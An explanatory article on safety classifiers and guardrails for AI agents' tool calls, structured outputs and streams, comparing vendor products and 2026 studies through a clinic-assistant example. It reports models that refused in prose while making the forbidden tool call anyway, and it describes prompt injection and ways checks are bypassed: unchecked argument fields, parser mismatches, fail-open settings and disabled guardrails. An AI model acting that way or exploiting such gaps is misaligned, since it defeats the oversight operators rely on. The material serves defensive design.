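# Safety classifiers for tool calls, structured outputs and streamed text

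## Safety classifiers, tool calls and streamed text

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI model and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Other software uses the estimate to let the text through, block it or hold it for a person to review. Developers first built these classifiers for chat, where they only had to read the user's prompt and the model's finished answer. Language models now also call software tools to send emails or issue refunds, produce structured data that only programs will read, and stream prose a few characters at a time as they generate it. Some of this output may never reach a classifier, and what does is in a form unlike the chat messages in most classifiers' training data.

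Many safety classifiers are language models. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard model as an auxiliary model specialised for safety that runs alongside a main model and assesses its inputs or outputs without modifying the main model. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a language model trained to label user prompts and model responses "safe" or "unsafe" and to list the categories of harm it found. Its score was the probability of the first word in its answer.

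### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually returns a set of numbers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, shows the complete result for one input, a still from a war film. The service scored the image in thirteen categories on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave violence 0.86 and marked that category true, but gave graphic violence 0.38 and marked it false. The other eleven scores were all below 0.01. The overall field, `flagged`, is true if any category is true.

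An application converts a score into a yes or no by treating text as unsafe when the score is above a threshold, which developers can set themselves. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes a wrapper around the same service that rejects a text when OpenAI flags it or when its highest category score exceeds a threshold the developer chose. At a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.38 for graphic violence would also count as a hit.

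The application has to do any blocking itself. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically, partly because a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. OpenAI also keeps updating the model behind the service, so existing thresholds may need resetting. The moderation step sometimes returns an error instead of scores, and the application needs a rule for that case. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as routers that block some items, pass others and defer the rest to a person or a stronger model, which in effect means setting two thresholds and deferring the items that score between them.

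Wherever the threshold sits, a classifier makes two kinds of error, and each has its own measure:

```
recall              = unsafe items flagged   / all unsafe items
false positive rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items
```

A miss is an unsafe item that the classifier does not flag. At 90% recall, the classifier misses one unsafe item in ten. Lowering the threshold raises recall and generally also raises the false positive rate.

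When unsafe items are rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant, which books appointments and writes to patients, sends 10,000 messages a month, of which 20 are unsafe. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 18 of the 20, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless messages. Roughly 85% of the messages the reviewer receives are therefore harmless.

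High recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier works well. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) had several models judge recorded steps taken by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions in other software. In one set of 1,220 steps, 352 were unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged all of them, a recall of 100%. But its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, which implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 harmless steps, a false positive rate of about 62%. If that classifier screened an assistant's actions, the assistant would get very little done. Pham and colleagues point out that a miss may let an unsafe action go ahead, while false positives block ordinary requests and may unfairly affect people whose language differs from the training data.

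### A tool call

A tool call is a model's request that an application run a named function with given values. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a request and a list of available tools; the model returns a call; the application runs the code; the application sends back the result; and the model writes its final answer or makes more calls. Each tool in the list has a name, a description and a set of parameters. An argument is the value the model supplies for a parameter.

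The clinic's assistant has a tool named `send_message`, with four parameters: recipient, subject, body and attachments. A patient, Ms Okafor, asks for written confirmation of her appointment. In OpenAI's current format, the model's output looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f2a",
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": "{\"recipient\": \"m.okafor@example.org\", \"subject\": \"Your appointment on 14 January\", \"body\": \"Dear Ms Okafor, your appointment with Dr Lindqvist is on Thursday 14 January at 10:20. Please bring your referral letter.\", \"attachments\": [\"directions.pdf\"]}"
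}
```

The whole object is the payload, and each named value in it is a field. The format is JSON, a common notation for passing data between programs. The `call_id` lets the application match the tool's result to the right call. The value of `arguments` is one long string containing the text of an object with four fields. JSON marks the start and end of a string with quotation marks, so every quotation mark inside the `arguments` string needs a backslash in front of it. The application has to parse the string to get four separate values. *Streaming messages* specifies that in Anthropic's interface, by contrast, the finished input to a tool is always an object.

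A response can contain no tool calls, one or several, and OpenAI recommends that developers assume several. Its interface also allows custom tools that take free text, such as a block of Python code, so the input may have no separate fields to parse. OpenAI's *Streaming events* warns that the model does not always generate valid JSON and may invent parameters that are not in the tool's definition, so the application should validate the arguments before running the tool.

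### Harmful words and harmful actions

If the body of the message to Ms Okafor contained a threat, a classifier could detect it from the body alone, because the harm would be in the words.

Now suppose the recipient's address belongs to no one connected with Ms Okafor, the subject is "Documents", the body is "Please find the file attached", and the attachment is her test results. The wording is polite, but the email sends a medical record from the clinic to a stranger. None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation service, which cover things like harassment, self-harm and violence, describes that harm. *Agent Safety From Within* makes much the same distinction, between harmful content expressed directly and unsafe tool use.

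To recognise the misdirected record, a classifier needs information about whose results the record contains, who asked for them and who is allowed to have them. Little of this is in the payload. *ToolSafe*, by Mou and colleagues, includes such context by defining a step's safety label as a function of the proposed action, earlier actions and their results, the user's original request and, where available, the tool specifications.

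They also sort unsafe calls in two ways. The first separates calls to harmful tools from calls that give risky arguments to a harmless tool, such as `send_message`. The second is by cause. A user may have asked for something malicious, or a third party may have planted instructions in material that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. At the clinic, a dishonest user or a doctored incoming email could lead to the same call. A mistake by the model could too, but the scheme leaves out that cause.

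### Structured outputs and streams

A structured output is a reply that the model must give in a declared format. It looks like a tool call but does not ask for a function to run. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* recommends tool calls for connecting a model to other systems and structured outputs for formatting its replies to the user. For example, a maths tutoring program can use structured outputs to display each step of a solution separately.

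The developer declares the format in a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields the payload may contain and of what type. If the clinic wanted a booking record from its assistant, the schema might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "patient": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "visit_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["new", "follow_up"]},
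    "note": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["patient", "date", "visit_type", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

and a matching answer:

```json
{
  "patient": "M. Okafor",
  "date": "2027-01-14",
  "visit_type": "follow_up",
  "note": "Patient will bring referral letter."
}
```

The last line of the schema forbids extra fields. `visit_type` can hold only one of two words, which leaves almost no room for harmful text, but `note` can hold anything. Payloads can be far larger than this, since OpenAI allows schemas with up to 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting. A refusal would not fit the schema, so the interface returns it in a separate field. If the model reaches its length limit or a content filter stops it midway, the application may receive an incomplete object that cannot be parsed.

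Streaming delivers output as the model generates it, whether that output is prose, a tool call or a structured output. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the server sends them in small messages called events. In Anthropic's format, one event opens a block of content, a series of "delta" events each add some text to it, and another event closes it. The text can be split anywhere, even in the middle of a word. For example, one text delta in Anthropic's examples is "ello frien".

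Arguments stream in the same way. In another of Anthropic's examples, a weather tool receives its location in these pieces:

```
{"location":
 "San
 Francisc
o,
 CA"}
```

The arguments of a streamed tool call arrive in fragments that do not form valid JSON until the last one arrives. By default, Anthropic's server waits until the model has completed a field, then sends that field in fragments. A faster option sends fragments as soon as the model starts a field, but Anthropic warns that the server does not validate them, so even the assembled string might not parse. OpenAI's API also sends fragments, followed by a "done" event that contains the entire call.

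### How a classifier built for prose can fail

Even an accurate classifier can't check text that it never receives. The OpenAI format for streamed chat puts prose in a field named `content` and tool calls in a separate field named `tool_calls`. If a developer connects a filter only to `content`, the filter works on conversation but receives nothing when the assistant calls `send_message`, so the call runs unchecked. Even a service designed to handle tools can leave some text out. OpenAI's moderation covers tool-call arguments and tool results where they appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas.

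A classifier may also receive the full text but misread its format. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model that its developers trained on prompts and responses. They scored it by F1, a 0-to-100 measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The model scored between 65.5 and 86.0 on eight tests of ordinary chat, but 9.8 on ATBench, a collection of trajectories (ordered records of an agent's requests, tool calls and results). The ATBench records differ from the chat tests in their cases as well as their format. To train the model on other formats, the same team took 1,000 cases from chat datasets, had a model rewrite them as conversations and agent records, and trained the guard model on all of them. Its ATBench score rose to 66.4, while its chat scores barely changed, so format seems to account for a good part of the gap. *ToolSafe* also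 reports low recall for chat guard models on some sets of tool calls. In *TraceSafe*, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that guarding such records takes skill at reading structure as well as safety training.

The scores become less trustworthy in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues measured how far the guard model's stated confidence was from its accuracy. The average gap was between 2 and 9 points out of 100 on chat, but 49 on ATBench. A threshold that a clinic had tuned on chat messages would have no clear meaning when applied to its assistant's tool calls.

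Even a competent classifier can misjudge text when it has only part of it. Suppose an assistant is streaming a reply to a patient, and the words so far are "You can stop taking your tablets". That looks like dangerous medical advice, but the next words, "once Dr Lindqvist has confirmed it", make the sentence harmless. A reply can just as easily start innocently and end harmfully. The same problem arises when a classifier receives one field of a payload without the others, or one call from a long series.

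Waiting for the complete text removes the ambiguity but delays the check. OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed response arrive only after the model has generated all of it, and by then a patient watching the screen may have read the whole message. Tool calls are easier because no reader is watching them appear, so an application can hold a call until the last fragment arrives. Not every application does this, and OpenAI lists handling arguments as soon as they are available as one use of streaming.

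## Points at which a tool call can be inspected

When Ms Okafor asks the clinic's assistant for written confirmation of her appointment, data passes between her, the model and the email tool five times before she gets a reply. A check can sit at each crossing:

```
Ms Okafor     ->  model          the model's input
model         ->  application    the model's output, with the proposed call
application   ->  send_message   before execution
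send_message  ->  model          after the result
model         ->  Ms Okafor      the final answer
```

If the task needs several tool calls, the middle three crossings repeat for each one.

A check on the model's input covers Ms Okafor's request and perhaps the earlier conversation. It can stop a threat or an openly malicious request, but it runs before the model has proposed a call with a recipient or an attachment. A check on the model's output covers the proposed call and any prose beside it. A check before execution covers the arguments that the application is about to use, and is the last one that can stop the email.

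Checking the result of `send_message` can't stop the email, because it has already been sent. Checks on results are more useful for tools that retrieve content. If the assistant opened an incoming email to look up an address, any instructions planted in that email would reach the model in the tool's result. A check on the final answer might not catch a misdirected email, since "I've sent your confirmation" reads the same whether the email went to Ms Okafor or to a stranger.

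### Checks that never receive the arguments

Most AI products call a configurable check, or a set of them, a guardrail. Some guardrails check only prompts and prose. Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for AI models, lets developers attach a guardrail to its Converse interface. The guardrail evaluates user prompts, system prompts and the text of responses. But according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, it does not evaluate the arguments of tool calls, the results the application returns, or the tools' descriptions and schemas. This is true of every filter in the guardrail, including the one for sensitive information.

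Running a check more often does not help if it never reads the tool call's arguments. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library has a component that runs checks before and after every model call, even when the model is only requesting a tool. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* warns that these checks read only the `content` field of a message, so they miss a social security number in the arguments of an email call. Tool results also skip the input checks.

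A message that holds only a tool call often has an empty `content` field, which some of the library's checks may flag as a violation. As a workaround, NVIDIA suggests switching off the output checks, but warns that this also removes the protection against bad tool results. It mainly suggests checking the final answer. That could stop the assistant from reading out a stranger's record to Ms Okafor, but it could not undo an email that a tool call had already sent.

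Two studies found that a model's words are often not a good guide to its actions, which weakens the case for checking its prose. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), every model tested sometimes refused a harmful request in its text and made the forbidden tool call anyway. About three-quarters of these cases involved a single forbidden call, so it is hard to explain them as a model trying things out before deciding to refuse. That may explain some of the cases with two calls.

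*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' behaviour in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, a model failed to behave safely with tools on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A filter that read only the prose would detect a refusal and let the whole response through, including the tool call.

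### Checks at the tool boundary

In a post on its security blog, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, the company lists four exposures that remain when guardrails cover only a model's prompts and responses:

- The model chooses a tool's arguments and the agent passes them on, with no check in between.
- Text from outside can influence the agent before any guardrail has evaluated it. It may come from tools or from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.
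- An agent may treat inaccurate or misleading material as authoritative, for example when it gives medical or legal advice.
- Where several agents work together, a badly designed one can pass harmful content to the others, and the guardrails on their models do not inspect what the agents exchange through tools.

AWS closes these gaps with three checkpoints, which developers add as hooks, functions that the agent library runs at fixed moments. The first hook checks incoming data before the model runs, the second checks the arguments before each tool call, and the third checks each tool's result. All three send the text to Bedrock's guardrail service. Developers can give each tool its own guardrail, such as strict content filtering for web search or a personal-data check for customer records.

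AWS says the first checkpoint checks user input, data from other agents, tool servers and retrieved documents, but the sample code checks only the text of the latest user message. The second hook submits arguments one at a time and skips any that are not plain strings. A clinic that copied the code would need to extend it to cover the other inputs and arguments.

Microsoft builds similar checks into Foundry, its platform for AI applications. A Foundry guardrail is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to check for it and what to do if it is found. Foundry supports four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool-call and tool-response points work only for agents. Both are in preview, as are agent guardrails as a whole, which apply only to agents that developers build in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. *Guardrails in Agent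 Studio* describes the same four points in a Cloudera product.

An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its underlying model. But if a developer assigns it one, that guardrail fully overrides the model's. Microsoft illustrates the rule with a model whose guardrail scans user input and output for violence at the High setting. An agent using that model has a guardrail that scans both at the Low setting and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. The agent's input and output then get the Low setting, and nothing scans its tool calls or their results for violence. The model's setting has no effect. (The names of the settings are easy to misread. Low flags anything of low severity or above, which should make it the strictest, yet Microsoft's table labels it the least restrictive.)

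A guardrail control can scan a tool's calls only if the tool supports moderation. Microsoft lists eight kinds that do, including Azure Functions, OpenAPI tools, browser automation and several tools that search the web or a company's own documents. Foundry could scan calls to the clinic's `send_message` tool if it were built as an Azure Function, but calls to a kind of tool not on the list would run unscanned even with a correctly configured control.

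OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, has separate guardrails for agents and for tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that an agent's input guardrails run only if it is the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails only if it produces the final answer. Suppose the clinic's patient-facing agent hands a task to a second agent, which sends an email and hands the task back. Neither the input nor the output guardrails of the second agent run. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to any tool that has side effects.

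A tool guardrail can check a call before the tool runs. According to OpenAI's *runToolInputGuardrails*, the check's input includes the function's name, its arguments as a string and the call's ID. A second guardrail can inspect the result afterwards. OpenAI's *Guardrails* limits both to function tools that developers create with the library's `tool()` function. They do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files, so some of an agent's most powerful actions need a different check. They also do not cover handoffs, in which one agent transfers a task to another, although the model requests a handoff much as it requests a tool. As of May 2026, OpenAI offered no direct way to set tool guardrails on an agent that a developer had wrapped as a tool.

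A check can also finish too late to stop a tool call. By default, the SDK runs input guardrails alongside the model to save time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when a guardrail is triggered. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the model wait until the guardrails finish.

### Framework, gateway or provider

Hooks and tool guardrails run inside the agent's program. A developer can instead put the check at a gateway, a server that relays calls between agents and tools, or leave it to the company that runs the model. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for controlling agents' actions, compares these arrangements by what they can inspect and how easily a call can bypass them. The ratings are design judgements, not test results. The table combines Errico's analysis with the product rules above.

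| Where the check runs | What it can inspect | What it can miss | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, conversation, arguments and results | Calls from code that does not pass through the hook | Anyone who can edit the agent's code |
| Gateway | Tool names, definitions, arguments and results | The user's request, unless the application forwards it; tools that do not use the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway or controls the network |
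| Model provider | Prompts, responses and whatever else the provider exposes | Fields that the provider leaves out | The provider, and customers with the right permissions |

The main advantage of a check inside the framework is its access to context. It could compare the recipient of the clinic's email with the address in Ms Okafor's record and with her request. But the check runs in the same program as an agent that reads untrusted text, and a bug or careless change could let calls bypass it. Errico rates its resistance to bypass as medium and a gateway's as high.

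AWS sells a gateway of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. In March 2026 it released a policy feature that lets security and compliance teams set rules for tool access and arguments without changing the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway checks each request against those rules before allowing access to a tool. In June AWS added classifiers for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), they can evaluate both the inputs to a tool and the outputs of actions the policy has authorised. An agent's developer cannot remove these checks by editing the agent.

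According to Errico, the gateway cannot check direct web requests, raw database connections, shell commands or access to local files, since none of these pass through it. A monitor in the computer's operating system is harder to avoid, but it records low-level events such as opening a network connection, which would not reveal that an agent was emailing a medical record. Errico therefore recommends the monitor only as a backstop and suggests combining several layers.

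*MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) shows how a gateway and an agent's own code can divide the work of inspection. Microsoft's toolkit defines eight intervention points. Posta's gateway can cover the four immediately before and after model calls and tool calls, while code inside the agent covers startup, user input, final output and shutdown.

Customers of a ready-made agent such as ChatGPT control neither its code nor its network, so they depend on the provider. Errico argues that providers should let customers' own policy services approve each action before it runs. Customers would still have to trust the provider to consult that service on every call.

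Providers differ in who can switch off their checks. On Bedrock, a customer can use account permissions to make guardrails mandatory for all its model calls, although this does not extend them to tool arguments. In Microsoft's Foundry, creating a guardrail requires the Account Owner role or higher, but a header on a single request can replace the model's usual guardrail with another existing one.

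Checks can also disappear by accident. A hosted agent runs with no content safety guardrail if the developer leaves out one optional setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. NVIDIA has an experimental engine that checks whether tool calls match the declared tools. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, if a developer misspells the name of the check in the configuration, the software may fall back to another engine that lacks the check and only log a warning. Errico proposes testing directly, by submitting a call that the policy forbids and confirming that it does not run.

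### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged tool call is to cancel it, but products differ in what the agent does next. Microsoft Foundry cancels the call and stops the agent until the user sends another message. It also stops the agent when a tool response is flagged, and it keeps the flagged content out of the agent's memory.

In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can set a tool guardrail either to halt the whole run with an error or to skip the call and return a message to the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, the message is an instruction to remove secrets before calling the tool. The model can then correct the call and continue. Returning a message would suit a clinic assistant that had put the wrong address in an email. It is riskier if planted instructions caused the call, because the model may try again in another form. An application therefore needs a limit on retries.

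When only part of the data is a problem, the check can change that part and let the rest through. Cloudera can replace sensitive values with placeholders. Posta's gateway can rewrite the arguments or the result of a call, for example by removing personal data from a database result before the agent reads it.

The application can also ask a person to approve a call. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then pauses before the call and returns its state. The application can store that state and resume the run once someone approves or rejects the action, even if that happens much later. Errico distinguishes this kind of approval from deferral, in which the system holds an action while it gathers missing information. Errico would deny a deferred action by default if no answer arrived in time. An agent can make hundreds of calls a minute, and Errico warns that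 reviewers facing that volume start approving requests without reading them.

Logging alone does not stop an action. Microsoft's Foundry can annotate a model's output without blocking it, but its controls for agents must also block. Logs are still useful alongside the other responses, and AgentCore records every policy decision for later audit. Errico asks for a signed record of each action, including its arguments. If a check blocked an email to keep private text from leaving the clinic, this record would still contain that text, so the log needs protection too.

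Finally, the check may fail to return a result. A system that fails closed then blocks the call, and one that fails open lets it through. Posta's gateway fails closed by default but allows either setting, whereas Errico's conformance rules forbid failing open. NVIDIA's engine also fails closed, with different error messages for an unavailable checker and a policy violation, so that the application can retry when that is worthwhile. If the clinic's system failed closed, patients would get no confirmations during an outage, but the system would send no unchecked email.

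## Parsing, schema validation and fixed rules

Before a classifier can judge the arguments of `send_message` properly, the application has to parse the string that holds them into separate values. Ordinary code can then settle many questions about the call, leaving less for the classifier to do.

### From one string to separate values

Once the complete string has arrived, the application parses it into an object in memory. Parsing also decodes escapes, which are codes that begin with a backslash and stand for other characters. The JSON standard, Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), allows any character to be written as an escape, so the same text can be spelled in several ways. For example, `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"` both decode to the same three characters, but a program that compares them before decoding may treat them as different. Similarly, a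 word filter that searches the raw string can miss a word written with escapes.

Next, the application walks through the object and collects every value, including those inside nested objects and lists. The message to Ms Okafor becomes:

```
recipient       m.okafor@example.org
subject         Your appointment on 14 January
body            Dear Ms Okafor, your appointment with Dr Lindqvist is ...
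attachments[0]  directions.pdf
```

A classifier that receives this list does not have to parse the JSON itself, which some guard models do badly. The list should include numbers and booleans, which AWS's sample hook skips. It should also include field names, because an address under `recipient` is where the email will go, while the same address in `body` may only be contact information. If the schema allows extra fields, the model generates their names, so those names can also contain harmful text. If the walk reaches a depth or length limit, the application should reject the payload rather than classify only part of it.

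The tool must then run on exactly the object that the application checked. A common shortcut is to check a parsed copy and send the original string to the tool, which parses it again. This is safe only if both parsers interpret the string the same way, which the JSON standard does not guarantee.

Parsers differ in how they handle duplicate names. If a payload has two fields called `recipient`, Bray warns that the receiving software's behaviour is unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return both. A checker could therefore approve one address while the tool sends the email to the other.

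Large numbers cause a similar problem. Many programs store numbers in a format that cannot represent every whole number above 2^53, which is about nine quadrillion. Suppose a patient's record number is 9007199254740993. A checker using that format would round it to 9007199254740992 and check permissions for the wrong record. A tool that handles large integers exactly would then open the record ending in 3, whose permissions were never checked.

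The JSON standard also lets parsers accept extensions and set their own limits on size and nesting, so one parser may accept a payload that another rejects. A string cut in the middle of a character's code can crash a parser or make two parsers report different lengths.

Bray's *The I-JSON Message Format* (2015) defines a stricter version of JSON that removes some of this uncertainty. It forbids duplicate names, including names that match only after their escapes are decoded. But the simplest protection is to parse the string once and give the same object to the checker and the tool. If the tool runs on another server and needs text, the application can write new JSON from the checked object instead of forwarding the model's string.

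### What a schema guarantees

Once the application has an object, a validator can compare it with the tool's schema. For the clinic's booking record, the validator would reject a missing date, an extra field or a `visit_type` of "urgent".

Strict output modes apply the schema earlier, while the model is generating the text. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how this works in SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running models. They convert the schema into a finite-state machine, which in effect lists the tokens the model may choose from at each point. When the model reaches the value of `visit_type`, for example, it can write only `new` or `follow_up`. This can also prevent a model from calling tools at all, because some models mark the start of a tool call with a special tag that the schema for the answer may not allow.

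OpenAI promises that output from its strict mode will not omit a required field or use a value outside a fixed list. Its older JSON mode guaranteed only valid JSON. When strict mode launched in 2024, Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that schemas had to forbid extra fields in every object and mark every field as required. These rules also help anyone writing a checker, who can tell in advance exactly which fields the output will contain.

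Validating the format is useful even in strict mode, though OpenAI lists not having to do so as a benefit of that mode. Refusals and cut-off answers can still break the format. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, also found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema language. With complex schemas, their strict modes could produce valid output less often than a schema written into the prompt. A validator takes little compute and catches these failures.

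A payload can match its schema and still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models chose the expected function and arguments, with and without a schema constraining their output. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls without the schema, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also measured format and content separately, and found that fixing the format still left content errors. Its content score for function calls gives half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so an email to the wrong address could get full marks.

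Safety has the same gap, since a threat in `body` is as valid a string as an appointment time.

### Narrowing the tool

A developer can avoid much of this problem by giving the model less room to write. Most of the clinic's emails are confirmations, cancellations and changes of time. A narrower tool for these might have the following schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {"type": "string", "enum": ["patient", "referring_doctor"]},
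    "template": {"type": "string", "enum": ["confirmation", "new_time", "cancellation"]},
    "appointment_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "attachments": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["directions.pdf", "parking.pdf"]}
    }
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "template", "appointment_id", "attachments"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model now chooses `patient` instead of supplying an address, and the application looks up the address in the signed-in patient's record. The subject and body come from a template written by the clinic's staff, and the application fills in the date and time. Test results are not on the list of attachments, so this tool cannot send a patient's medical record to a stranger. None of the four values contains free text, so a classifier has no free text to check.

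Templates make the tool less flexible. Staff have to write and maintain them, and can't use the tool to answer an unusual question, such as whether a patient should stop taking a medicine before a scan. The clinic could keep `send_message` for those replies and run a classifier only on them, so the classifier would have far fewer emails to check.

A value that the schema permits can also be wrong. The model might choose `cancellation` when Ms Okafor asked for a confirmation. The schema requires only that `appointment_id` is a whole number, so the application has to check the clinic's records to find out whether the appointment is hers.

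### Rules that use records and history

A few lines of code can look up the appointment and block the call if it belongs to another patient. A rule like this needs no model and always gives the same answer for the same facts. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system of such rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

LeanGuard intercepts each tool call and treats it as untrusted. It takes the facts it needs from a snapshot of the application's own database, so the model cannot satisfy a rule just by claiming that something is true. In one example, LeanGuard does not accept a note planted in a tool's output as evidence that a customer has already approved an exchange. Approval must come from a separate confirmation screen. It can be used once, and only for the exact action and arguments shown there.

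A policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The decision is:

```
allow  =  at least one permit holds
          and every applicable requirement holds
          and no applicable forbid holds
          and every rule evaluates without an error
```

With no permit, the answer is no. If data is missing or malformed, the last line makes the system fail closed.

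Rules can also refer to earlier events. A policy can require an agent to read an order before changing it, or allow only one change per order. LeanGuard records an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use action while the result of the first attempt is unknown. At the clinic, the same approach could stop the assistant from sending a confirmation twice when the email server responds slowly.

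Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the mathematical definition of its policy. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so the checking adds no delay to individual calls. But the proofs do not show that the policy is sensible, that the database facts are accurate or that every call passes through LeanGuard. They also do not cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of approval.

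The team tested LeanGuard on customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. In 1,390 runs without a guard, the agents completed at least 33 calls that broke the policy. With LeanGuard they completed none, as its design ensures. The task success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when denials gave no reason. When denials named the broken rule and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

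In a second test, on a set of attacks called DTap, the agents had permission to read certain records but not to change anything. Attacks in the user's prompt succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, and attacks planted in data succeeded 3.8% of the time, down from 22.3%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely involved changing a record, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The loss elsewhere therefore came largely from the read-only permissions, which would, for example, prevent a clinic assistant from booking an appointment.

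LeanGuard also does not check prose. Some attacks in customer service and travel needed only a harmful reply, and 30.2% of these succeeded with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without a guard. An application that uses rules like these still needs a classifier for what the assistant writes.

Writing the policies took a fair amount of work. The customer-service tests needed 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. An AI tool drafted the rules from written policies, and people corrected the drafts. For DTap, the team reviewed 199 descriptions of what individual tools accept and change, which covered only seven of the benchmark's 14 areas. Some tools are too general to describe this way. For example, LeanGuard cannot determine what an arbitrary shell command will change, so it blocks the command.

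Fixed rules can sometimes also help find a correction for a denied call. The team replayed 252 denied calls that might have been allowed with different arguments. A search in Lean found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The live system does not yet use this search.

### Fixed rules compared with a model

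*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a language model that checks each call. It simulated a shop whose AI assistant had 33 tools and a written policy. Some simulated customers tried to talk the assistant into breaking the policy, while others made legitimate requests.

The first defence, Tool-Guard, runs a chain of rules for each tool that changes data. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the shop's policy. The rules use the call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results, but not the conversation. The second, Policy-Guard, gives a model the policy, the whole conversation, the proposed call and a handwritten checklist. When either defence blocks a call, it returns an explanation so that the assistant can try again.

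With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the fixed rules blocked 3 of 232 calls, none of them in a conversation with a legitimate customer. The model verifier blocked 51 of 264 calls, and in 8.2% of the legitimate conversations it never approved a call that the policy allowed. The table combines the results for six assistants.

| | Fixed rules | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,541 | 1,948 |
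| Calls blocked | 109 | 627 |
| Legitimate conversations with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Legitimate conversations in which an authorised call never got through | 0% | 8.1% |
| Attacks that still led to a forbidden or unauthorised action (17.3% with no defence) | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Extra model calls per conversation | 0 | 0.91 |

When the fixed rules blocked a call in a legitimate conversation, the assistant had always made a mistake. Correcting those mistakes helped raise its success rate with legitimate customers from 92.7% to 95.6%. The model verifier lowered the success rate to 85.9%. It usefully held 175 authorised calls until the assistant had completed a missing step, but it never approved another 147 authorised calls. In one case, the customer's profile contained an approval for a refund, which is how the shop records a completed review. The verifier found the approval but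 blocked the refund three times for lack of evidence that the review had taken place.

The rules blocked few calls from Opus, partly because Opus attempted few forbidden actions and partly because the rules cannot detect every forbidden action. In a separate test, they stopped 21 of 23 forbidden calls and let two through because only the conversation showed what was wrong. The clinic could have the same problem with an honest patient. If Ms Okafor mentioned that she no longer used the email address on file, a rule comparing the recipient with her record would still approve an email to that address.

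Fixed rules take little compute, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that each rule in a Tool-Guard chain may look up facts in the database. A call has to pass every rule to be approved, and checking stops at the first rule it fails. The model verifier's weakness is that it fails open, so when 22 of its checks failed in the tests, the calls went ahead.

The two defences differed modestly in how well they stopped attacks, and that difference is uncertain because the tests came from only 17 scenarios in one simulated shop. The difference in their effect on legitimate customers is much clearer. An application could run fixed rules on every call and use a model only for the calls that depend on what someone said.

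Some systems described as rules are really models. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, call their three guardrails "rule-based", but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- Argument validation checks the arguments against the schema and the context, for example whether a necessary user ID is present.
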